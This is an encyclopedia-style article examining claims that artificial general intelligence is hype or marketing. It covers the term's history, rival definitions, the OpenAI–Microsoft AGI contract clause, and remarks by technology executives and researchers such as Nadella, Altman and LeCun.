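# Claims that artificial general intelligence is hype or marketing

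## What AGI means and what it is to call it hype

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Researchers agree on little beyond that and have no common test for it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies that say they are trying to build it. People in the field call them frontier labs because they train the most capable AI models. Most of those models are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text. With further training, they can hold conversations, write software and work through tasks on a computer. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the computer scientist François Chollet released in 2019, a model must work out the pattern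 in a few grids of coloured squares and produce the next grid.

Superintelligence is the usual word for AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe it as a system more capable than a large organisation of humans. Since 2025, some companies have used this word where they used to say AGI.

Since about 2023, some executives, researchers and social critics have called much of the talk about AGI hype. Calling a claim hype means saying that it goes beyond the evidence and raises expectations, whether or not the person making the claim believes it. Whether this criticism is fair depends a good deal on what AGI means, and the term has had several meanings in its short history.

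### From a paper on war to a company charter

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud, a physicist, worried mainly about self-copying molecular machines that could fill an arsenal in days, and he thought AI would make matters worse. By advanced artificial general intelligence he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. He added that such systems would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He cared about whether a machine could replace people at tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

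Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's use of the phrase, and a few years later another group came up with it independently. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that "in 2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and could not find a title. They had been calling it "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed Artificial General Intelligence. Goertzel did not love it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel dates the book to 2005. Both accounts agree that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper, or at least that Goertzel's circle learned of it only afterwards.

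The book defines an AGI as a system that has some self-understanding and control over itself, solves a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learns to solve problems that it did not know about when its makers built it. This definition does not refer to human ability, but Peter Voss, who worked with Goertzel and Legg on popularising the term, described a system that could learn to "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". The term did not begin as marketing, whatever it has since become. In those years it was used by a small and unfashionable group. Funding for ambitious AI had dried up in the 1990s, and Goertzel has said that people took anyone who talked of building thinking machines for "a nutcase".

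AGI became a corporate goal with OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded in late 2015. OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard was now economic work rather than mental ability. Under this definition, a system does not qualify if it needs close human supervision or only matches human performance. OpenAI did not specify which work counts as valuable, how much of it makes "most", or who would decide. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) restated the goal as making machines "smarter than people", which is a different standard, and both readings have been in use since. The OpenAI principles that Altman published in 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

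### How far the definitions differ

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford hold one of the more permissive views of AGI. They argued in a 2023 essay that it had already arrived, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Agüera y Arcas told the journalist George Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. He considers the first LLMs general even though they were barely articulate, because predicting text well takes a lot of knowledge about the world and opens up an unlimited range of requests.

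Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), rates AI systems separately on performance and breadth. Its six performance levels run from no AI to superhuman, which means outperforming every person. The chess computer Deep Blue reaches the "virtuoso" level, at or above 99% of skilled adults, but only as a narrow system. The framework listed no general system at that level.

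In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a fixed human standard for AGI, which must match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took the abilities to be tested from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model in the study of human intelligence tests, and split them into ten domains such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and AGI means 100%. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. The group calls its target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and does not offer the score as a forecast of automation.

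A much higher bar appears in some forecasting work, where the target is a system that equals or beats the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, learning new skills included. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list this among eight definitions in circulation and conclude that AGI is a "family of related concepts" with no single threshold. (Their report, from the research organisation RAND, is itself a curiosity: by its own account language models drafted most of the prose and the human researchers checked it.)

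Two hypothetical systems illustrate the differences. The Clerk does nearly all paid desk work unsupervised and better than the people who do it now, but it retains nothing from one day to the next. The All-Rounder matches a well-educated adult at every mental task but isn't an expert at any.

| Definition | The Clerk | The All-Rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: open-ended competence | AGI | AGI |
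| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | AGI, if desk work makes up most valuable work | Probably not: specialists do much of the paid work |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult | Not AGI: without memory storage it cannot pass 90% | AGI |
| Best professionals at virtually every cognitive task | Not AGI: it cannot keep a new skill | Not AGI |

Two people can agree about everything a machine does and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In 2023, for example, a Microsoft team reported that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the dispute that followed was mostly over whether the model's behaviour counted as general intelligence, since people largely agreed on what the behaviour was.

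The choice of words also shifts forecasts. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap is reasonable, because a machine may be able to do a job long before employers install it, but deployment delays are unlikely to explain all of it. Changing how a question is framed, while keeping its definition the same, can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

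### Three different complaints

People who call AGI hype may mean that the term has no fixed meaning, that the forecasts or reported achievements go beyond the evidence, or that people make the claims for gain. They often switch between these meanings within a single statement.

The complaint about content is the easiest to support. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" provides no fixed point of comparison, because humans differ widely in ability, schooling and the tools they have. Many definitions also come from the firms whose products they describe. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that this makes agreement even less likely, because each company's definition tends to reflect the features of its own best model. Money can also depend on the definition, as it did in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, which tied Microsoft's access to future technology to whether OpenAI had declared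 AGI.

Still, a contested term can be meaningful. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of concepts, including democracy, whose proper use rival parties dispute without end, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* places general intelligence in that class. People disagree about what democracy is, but an election observer's report is meaningful because the observer says what she checked. In the same way, a forecast of AGI that comes with a definition can be right or wrong, however many other definitions exist. The objection that the term is empty applies to speakers who won't define it, or who change their definition when the predicted date arrives.

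The three complaints are also independent of one another. Suppose a retired professor, with no shares and nothing to sell, announces that AGI will arrive by 2030, but gives a different answer each time someone asks what would count as AGI. His claim is empty, but it is hardly an exaggeration, because it asserts nothing definite, and he gains nothing by making it.

Suppose a researcher publishes a list of 500 office tasks, defines AGI as a system that does all of them as well as the average office worker, and predicts it within two years. She believes this so firmly that she turns down a good job elsewhere. Two years later, the best system can do 200 of the tasks that well. Her prediction was precise, and acting on it cost her money, but it was false.

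The founder of a small company might tell investors that his software will handle 90% of customer calls without human help by December. He has run no tests and says this because he wants their money. If the software handles 93% of the calls in December, his claim was true, even though he was careless about the truth when he made it.

### What a motive is worth as evidence

The founder's case shows why "they would say that" does not refute a claim. A claim about when machines will reach some ability is true or false because of what the machines can do, whatever the speaker's financial interest. Logicians class the contrary inference as an ad hominem argument. Motives still matter a great deal in deciding how much to trust a speaker, because most listeners cannot inspect a frontier lab's unreleased models and have to rely in part on what insiders tell them.

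Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, the weight of someone's testimony depends on how much likelier they would be to give it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a listener puts the chance of AGI within three years at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. A disinterested expert would predict it 80% of the time if it were coming and 20% of the time if it were not. The expert's prediction multiplies the odds by four, which raises the listener's estimate to 50%. A chief executive in the middle of a funding round might predict it 95% of the time if it were coming and 90% of the time if it were not. Her prediction multiplies the odds by only 95/90, which raises the estimate to about 21%.

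She has told him almost nothing. But her motive does not make the claim less likely, and a critic who concludes that it is false because she profits from it makes about as large a mistake as the investor who takes her at her word. However, if she could easily have shown good evidence and offered only her assurance, the missing evidence counts somewhat against her claim.

If she supports the claim with evidence that outsiders can examine, such as a test they can rerun, they can judge the claim by the result. Her interest is then mainly a reason to ask whether she chose the test to make her product look good and withheld other results. Checking this takes longer than guessing at motives, which may be why people do it less.

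Altman told an interviewer in the summer of 2025 that AGI was "not a super-useful term". This could pass for an admission against interest, since his company had raised billions with the help of the idea. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, disagreed. He told Sharon Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, that dropping the word was a way to avoid regulation while the company went on building ever more powerful models. Tegmark may be right, but if using the word and dropping it can both look self-serving, we cannot tell from the speaker's interest whether AGI is near.

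Some of those who call AGI hype, in one form or another, run or finance technology businesses. Among them, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and David Sacks, then the US government's "AI czar", have both called it overhyped. Others are academics such as Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who told Science News in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) that the public has to pick its way through marketing hype, science fiction and actual science. Social critics go further and see the term as a way to gather money and political influence. The heads of several frontier labs reject the charge, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though Amodei dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI". Researchers such as Agüera y Arcas, who think AGI is already here, also reject it, as do safety campaigners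 like Tegmark, who fear that the public will hear "hype" and stop paying attention. Goertzel fits neither group, since he spread the term AGI around the world but does not think today's systems deserve it.

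## Technology executives who call AGI a marketing term

Several of the harshest critics of the term AGI run companies that sell AI. Most of them think the technology is very important, and some make large claims about their own products. They object to the label and to rivals who announce that they have achieved AGI or soon will.

### Nadella's growth test

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, criticized the hype around AGI in February 2025. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what Microsoft would do if its yearly AI revenue kept growing at the same rate, from $13 billion to $130 billion in about four years. Nadella replied that growth in the wider economy had to come first. He said the industry was getting "a little bit ahead of ourselves with all this AGI hype" and that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "just nonsensical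 benchmark hacking". (Benchmark hacking means raising a system's score on a test without improving the ability behind the score.) He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution, as its promoters say, it should raise economic output, and that "the real benchmark" was a world economy growing at 10%.

An economy that grows by a fraction g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Nadella mentioned several growth rates in the same answer, and the table shows what each would mean for a world economy of about $100 trillion, which is Patel's figure.

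| Yearly growth | Extra output in the first year | Years to double | Size after 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 trillion | 35 | 2 times |
| 5% | $5 trillion | 14 | 5.5 times |
| 7% | $7 trillion | 10 | 11 times |
| 10% | $10 trillion | 7 | 28 times |

Nadella was loose with these numbers. He named growth rates of 10% and 7%, and then 5% for rich countries after inflation, which would lead to very different outcomes over a working life. He also said that rich countries grow at about 2%, or zero after inflation, but the growth rates statisticians usually quote already exclude inflation. Economic historians usually estimate that British output grew by around 2% a year or less for most of the Industrial Revolution, well below 10%, so AI could fall far short of Nadella's benchmark and still change the economy faster than steam did.

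The test also does not separate what machines can do from how quickly firms put them to use. Later in the conversation Patel asked how fast companies would take up AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Nadella said adoption would be "a real challenge", because firms would have to change how they work. He recalled how a multinational made its forecasts before personal computers. Faxes went round, somebody turned them into a memo, and people entered numbers by hand. Email and spreadsheets replaced this process, but companies had to reorganise the work around them.

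If a machine that met every definition of AGI went on sale in January and firms took five years to rebuild their work around it, economic growth would barely change in the first year. If AI made a third of the economy grow by 20% a year while the rest grew by 2%, total growth would be 8%, still below the 10% mark. Growth of 10% would be very strong evidence that AI had become extraordinary. The absence of such growth so far is decent evidence against the claim that the transformation has already happened, but much weaker evidence about what the best systems can do.

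Patel also asked why Microsoft was spending about $80 billion and not $800 billion if 10% growth, worth an extra $10 trillion a year, was a serious possibility. Nadella answered that supply and demand have to match at some point, and that a company can "go off the rails" by hyping itself on the supply side. He uses what customers pay to run AI models as a check on how much to build. His position is consistent and much more cautious than a 10% target sounds, because he wants evidence of rapid growth from customers' spending before he bets the company on it.

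Nadella's view of AGI also suits Microsoft. He told Patel that the companies with the biggest data centres would do well from AI whichever model won, and called AI workloads "manna from heaven" for the cloud business. He expected no single model maker to win everything, partly because open-source alternatives would hold the others back. AI would then be a commodity, and Microsoft would rent out the machines that run it. If one lab reached AGI first and pulled ahead, that lab would have more bargaining power. But Microsoft also gains when investors believe that OpenAI is close to AGI, because it owned about 27% of OpenAI by October 2025, a stake that Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion.

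### The AGI clause in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

Nadella had a more specific reason to dislike self-declared milestones, because Microsoft had signed a contract under which it could lose a great deal if OpenAI declared AGI.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), traces the clause through the companies' public statements. When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital but did not want to become a product company. Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI had promised to build AGI for the benefit of humanity, and the clause prevented an investor from holding commercial rights to it.

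Such a clause requires a way to tell when AGI has arrived, and the definition in OpenAI's charter is far too loose for that. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted a financial definition in an unpublished 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, which OpenAI had capped at about $100 billion.

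The profit threshold is plainly a poor definition of intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in net profit in 2024, largely from advertising, and nobody took that as a sign of AGI. A machine that matched people at every mental task might also earn very little if competitors had one too. The threshold made more sense as a contract term because it protected Microsoft from losing its rights before the early investors had their money. But it referred to the *ability* to generate profits, and two companies could easily disagree about a system's potential earnings.

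Until October 2025, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let OpenAI alone decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. Goldman reported that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal. She also cited a Wired story about an argument inside OpenAI over a paper on measuring AI progress. Some people there thought that publishing it could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. If that report is right, the contract had begun to affect which research OpenAI would publish, and scientists had a financial reason to leave the term vague.

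In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any models that reached AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. According to OpenAI's announcement, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, but the payments would be spread over a longer period than before.

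Shortly after the new deal, Nadella told investors on an earnings call that he did not expect AGI "as defined, at least by us in our contract" to arrive "anytime soon", according to the technology site Digitpatrox. He was referring to the contract's definition, so the remark is weak evidence of how capable he expected AI to become. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

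Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the clause. In a statement on 27 April, which Microsoft (2026) published in matching terms, OpenAI (2026) said that its revenue payments will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage stays the same, but the total is now capped. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud company. Neither statement contains the word AGI. Willison concluded that, "as far as I can tell", the clause was dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion.

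In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might mark the start of an "AGI era". Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. According to the technology writer M. G. Siegler, Brockman replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, the same claim might have started a legal dispute with OpenAI's largest backer. By September 2026 it committed the company to nothing, which makes it weaker evidence that such an era had begun.

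### Mensch, Benioff and Amodei

Arthur Mensch runs Mistral AI, a French company that competes with OpenAI. In April 2024 he told the New York Times that a "very religious" fascination was behind the eagerness of technology's biggest names to declare that AI would surpass people, as Fortune (2024) reported. This accusation partly conflicts with the claim that AGI is marketing, because it implies that these people believe what they say, which marketers need not do, and would probably keep saying it even when it cost them money.

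Mensch's business depends on customers who think the AI race is still open. If an American lab were about to build a machine that could do everything, they would have little reason to buy from a smaller European rival. According to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, he also told a parliamentary inquiry that the next 24 months would decide whether Europe keeps a meaningful share of the value AI creates or becomes a customer of American and Chinese suppliers. That forecast may be correct, but it is also convenient for the head of Europe's best-known AI company because it gives Europe a reason to back its own AI companies soon.

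Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said in August 2025 that he was "extremely suspect" of anyone who used the initials AGI, and that "we have all been sold a lot of hypnosis" about what AI was going to do. He was speaking on the 20VC podcast. The host had read him a claim by David Luan, who led Amazon's AGI laboratory, that fewer than a thousand people in the world could contribute much to building the most advanced AI. Benioff said Luan's job title "sounds like an oxymoron". Gizmodo's *Marc Benioff Can’t Get Enough of the AI Hype* reports the exchange and notes that he did not rule AGI out, saying only that it "isn't the state of technology today".

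Some of Marc Benioff's objections don't apply to AGI as it is usually defined. He objected that AI is not a person and is not conscious, but hardly any definition of AGI requires either, and Gubrud had set consciousness aside when he first used the phrase in 1997. Benioff also makes much larger claims for AI than his tone suggests, including that it does half of the work at Salesforce. If this were literally true, and true of other firms, the world would be close to the threshold of "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. That figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that the people talking about AGI are hypnotists.

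Benioff had used the word "hypnosis" before, against a different product. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO wants to "break the hypnosis" coming from major AI vendors* describes a press briefing at Dreamforce 2024, Salesforce's annual conference, where he compared Microsoft's Copilot assistant to Clippy, the cartoon paperclip that used to interrupt Microsoft Office users. He said the industry had invested two or three hundred billion dollars and asked what productivity gains customers had seen from it. That was a fair question, but he seems to use "hypnosis" to mean the AI that other companies sell. Salesforce launched Agentforce, its own system for building AI agents, at the same conference, and Benioff said he wanted a billion consumers to be dealing with agents by the following year's event.

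Dario Amodei of Anthropic also dislikes the term AGI, but he does not share the doubts about what is coming. Goldman quotes him as saying that "powerful AI", the term he prefers, could arrive by 2027 and bring a new age of health and abundance, if it does not kill everyone first. An executive who rejects the word AGI may therefore mean that the machines are far off, that rivals exaggerate, or only that he wants a better name for something he expects within a couple of years. Readers cannot tell which he means from a headline saying that he has turned against AGI.

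### The argument they share

Nadella, Mensch and Benioff disagree about a good deal, but their remarks amount to the same argument against the term AGI. The term has no agreed definition, so companies can change its meaning as their products change, and those that announce AGI, or say it is near, are judging their own work. Outsiders therefore learn very little from an announcement of AGI.

The contract's history supports each step of this argument. Within eight years OpenAI had defined AGI as outperforming people at work, had reportedly defined it again in terms of $100 billion in profits, and had a president who called the whole idea spiritual. For most of that time, OpenAI could also decide for itself whether it had achieved AGI. The charter's definition is unstable even when nobody is trying to stretch it. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the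 Australian technology magazine Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. The same machine could therefore meet the definition in a country where translators and accountants are well paid and fail to meet it in one where most paid work is on farms.

The argument is good, but it applies only to announcements. An empty announcement, like a speaker's financial interest, is no reason to think that the systems are weak or that forecasts of much stronger ones are wrong. Outside verification would answer the complaint about self-certification, and the expert panel of October 2025 was an attempt to provide it. The panel seems to have disappeared along with the clause.

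The executives could also apply this argument to their own products more often. Benioff's "half of the work" is his company's own figure, based on a definition of work that outsiders cannot check. Nadella's measure, economic growth, is better in this respect because national statistics offices calculate it and Microsoft cannot change the result.

### Altman's record on the word

Sam Altman is one of these executives and also a target of their criticism. He has complained about the term AGI for longer than many of its critics, but he has continued to use it.

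In an interview that Bloomberg published on 5 January 2025, Sam Altman said that AGI had "become a very sloppy term", according to the PYMNTS article *Sam Altman*. OpenAI tracks its progress on a five-level scale, and he pointed out that each level has people who would call it AGI. In the same month he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Both statements can be true if OpenAI knew how to build something that would meet any reasonable definition of AGI. If he meant that, he could have said which definition was the hardest to meet.

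Later that year he said at a conference held by the data company Snowflake that "mostly the question of what AGI is doesn't matter", and that the same person will often define it in different ways. AI Magazine (2025) took this as a sign that he thought the debate a distraction. In August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". Sun (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance*, reports that he acknowledged GPT-5 could not keep learning on its own but still expected breakthroughs in mathematics and science within two years. Gizmodo reports that he called the model "generally intelligent" but not AGI because it did not continuously learn, so he did have a working definition of the term at this point.

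A few months later he gave a different account. On the Big Technology podcast, in remarks that Windows Central transcribed, he said of AGI that "we never defined that". He proposed that everyone agree it "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, at least so far, and talk about superintelligence from now on. But OpenAI had defined AGI in its 2018 charter, and by the standard he had given the previous August, the lack of continuous learning meant that AGI had not yet arrived. He may have changed his mind about that standard, but it seems more likely that he was improvising and had never cared much about it.

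Altman was interviewed in the opening episode of the Sources podcast, which appeared on 1 September 2026, according to Sources' *Trailer*. Information Age quotes him there calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". He said that declaring AGI would have no significance at all, and that people at OpenAI talk much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence". Two days later OpenAI released Astra, and Brockman made his remark about the AGI era. Altman had told important customers at a preview that he expected Astra to invent new things in a way that matters, which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026).

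On a charitable reading, these statements are compatible. If machines improve gradually and unevenly, any date for the arrival of AGI would be arbitrary, like the birthday on which a child legally becomes an adult. Someone who thinks this way could consistently say that the milestone is meaningless, that it is "sort of" behind us and that the next few years will be astonishing. Altman probably believes something close to this, as his phrase "continuous ramp" suggests. But this view does not explain why he and Brockman keep using the term when they introduce products.

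Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, agreed with Altman that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, but added that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which in his view needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, at a valuation of more than $852 billion. Walsh may well be right about the motive, though outsiders can't easily tell whether investors were paying for the AGI label or for the company's revenue and products. Tegmark's guess in 2025, that OpenAI would find it smarter to keep its talk of AGI to private meetings with investors, seems less accurate, since Brockman welcomed the AGI era in front of the press.

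### Superintelligence as the replacement

Like Altman, other technology executives were moving away from the term "AGI". By late 2025, according to Digitpatrox, Meta was promising "personal superintelligence", Microsoft "humanist superintelligence" and Amazon "useful general intelligence", while Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that he tended "to steer away from AGI conversations". Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) noted that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was still using "personal superintelligence" in July 2026, when he published an essay in favour of making such systems widely available.

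In early November 2025, about a week after Microsoft and OpenAI announced new contract terms, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, set up the MAI Superintelligence Team. The old deal had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and had limited the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. About nine months before the team was founded, Nadella had dismissed AGI milestones, yet superintelligence is supposed to be greater than AGI. Suleyman described the team's goal as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities", without specifying a level.

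Replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence" does not obviously make it easier to say when the goal has been reached. Superintelligence usually means a higher bar than AGI, so a company that adopts the term is promising more, but in practice the word is often used for something less ambitious. Daniel Saks, who runs Landbase, a company that sells AI agents, told Goldman that the future lay in separate models that achieve superhuman performance in particular fields. Agüera y Arcas's pocket calculator would meet that standard, since it is superhuman at arithmetic. If "superintelligence" can mean a very good specialist tool, a firm can claim to have reached it sooner than it could claim AGI, while using a grander-sounding word.

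The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, describes these changes as deliberate. It accuses the companies of eroding a once clear and agreed meaning of AGI by using the term interchangeably with superintelligence and attaching both to familiar products. The complaint about mixing the terms is fair, but the meaning of AGI doesn't seem to have been agreed earlier, since Gubrud, Goertzel's circle and OpenAI each meant something different from the beginning. A simpler explanation for the changes is that GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a leap, which made a word that had raised expectations awkward to use. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AGI "within three to five years" in April 2025 and by that August was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. He was no longer running a frontier lab, so a product strategy probably doesn't explain his change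 of tone.

Some observers welcomed the retreat. Christopher Symons, the chief AI scientist of the health company Lirio, told Goldman that the people promoting AGI draw resources away from applications that could help society now. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the argument about names was distracting people from what the companies were doing. He said some of them were explicitly trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that this was dangerous "whatever you call this".

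Adler's reply can be extended, because people can agree that AI is becoming more general without agreeing on where AGI begins. The writer Robin Sloan, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that the important part of "artificial general intelligence" is the middle word. Earlier landmark systems such as LeNet (an early neural network), AlphaGo (which played the board game Go) and AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins) each had one purpose. Language models broke that pattern, as Agüera y Arcas also argues. On this view, "general" marks a real difference between kinds of machine, and anyone can see that difference without a fixed threshold for AGI.

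The term AGI is not empty if people use it to describe a direction of progress. For example, one can check the claim that AI systems became much more general between 2020 and 2026 by counting the kinds of task that a single system handles. A claim that AGI arrived on a particular date needs a boundary. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft needed one too, so the lawyers added a figure for profits. The companies removed the term after nearly seven years, apparently without ever having had to apply it.

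## Researchers who say the claims outrun the science

While technology executives mostly object to the term AGI, a number of researchers object to the forecasts, arguing that talk of human-level machines within a few years goes well beyond what anyone has demonstrated. Some think today's methods lack something general intelligence requires. Others think high test scores are a poor guide to whether a machine can do a job, or doubt that reaching AGI would matter as much as people suppose. Most of them made these arguments before the 2026 models appeared, and those models have weakened some of the arguments more than others.

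### What language models may lack

Yann LeCun helped invent the convolutional neural network, a design that much of image recognition relies on, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in November 2025. He uses LLMs and thinks they are valuable, but he holds that predicting the next word cannot lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that language is unusually easy to predict because it has a limited set of symbols, and a model can learn how probable each one is to come next. The physical world, by contrast, is continuous and noisy. *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步*, the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網's account of a mid-2026 interview, includes his example of someone pushing an open bottle full of water. Anyone can see that it may fall, but nobody can say which way, let alone how the light on the glass will change.

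In that interview LeCun described two defects in LLMs that he thinks add-ons such as web search cannot fix. A person about to cross a road quickly simulates what will happen if she steps out now or waits a few seconds. An LLM can write a sentence about what might happen, but LeCun thinks it has no simulator and is repeating patterns from its training text. He also thinks it cannot plan properly, because its step-by-step reasoning picks the text that sounds like the better plan without working out how each action would change the world. When people asked whether they should walk to a car wash 100 metres away, many LLMs recommended walking because it was close, although the car has to get there too.

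LeCun also argues from quantity. In February 2026 he told a summit in India that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the visual data a child takes in during its first four years, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. If the child is awake for 16,000 hours in that time, that is about 1.7 megabytes a second. The comparison treats every byte as equally useful, but most of what the eye takes in each second repeats the second before, while a page of text holds what somebody thought worth writing down. Children who are blind from birth also grow up with ordinary intelligence on far less data, though they have touch, hearing and a body to act with, which could support LeCun's argument.

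His alternative is a "world model", a system that learns to predict a simplified summary of what will happen next and ignores details such as the reflections on the bottle. It would simulate the results of several possible actions and choose among them, and an LLM would still handle language. LeWorldModel, an early example that appeared in March 2026, succeeded in 96% of attempts at Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into position, and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. The result is respectable, but Push-T is a toy problem, far simpler than tidying a kitchen. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded to pursue the idea, has raised $1.03 billion, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, so he too has a financial interest in the answer.

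LeCun predicted in the mid-2026 interview that by early 2027 the need for a new approach would be obvious to everyone, even if nobody had found one yet. That is hard to check, so his comparisons with animals and teenagers make better tests. On 12 October 2026, about five weeks after OpenAI released Astra, he told an audience in Seoul that nobody had built a car that can drive itself everywhere, whereas any teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. He again acknowledged that LLMs do very well at code and mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. He would be wrong if a system built mainly by language-model methods learned to drive in a few hours or ran a stranger's household.

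Results on ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version of Chollet's benchmark, are already awkward for LeCun, who said in February that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions. The benchmark puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, which runs the test, describes how Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how the mechanisms moved and which moves to make in which order. In a maze game where it could also run code, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. This looks a lot like predicting the consequences of actions. LeCun could fairly reply that the games are small and follow fixed rules, unlike a kitchen, but that leaves him with a narrower claim. He accepts that LLMs can handle code, mathematics and law, so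 someone who defines AGI by desk work could share his doubts about robots and still expect AGI soon.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks generalise poorly. He says they do well near their training examples but fail unpredictably further away, and that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols and rules, like those of algebra, as well as neural networks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related point in 2025 in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. He said that current networks represent concepts piecemeal, with gaps, and that this is why ordinary players can easily beat supposedly superhuman Go programs.

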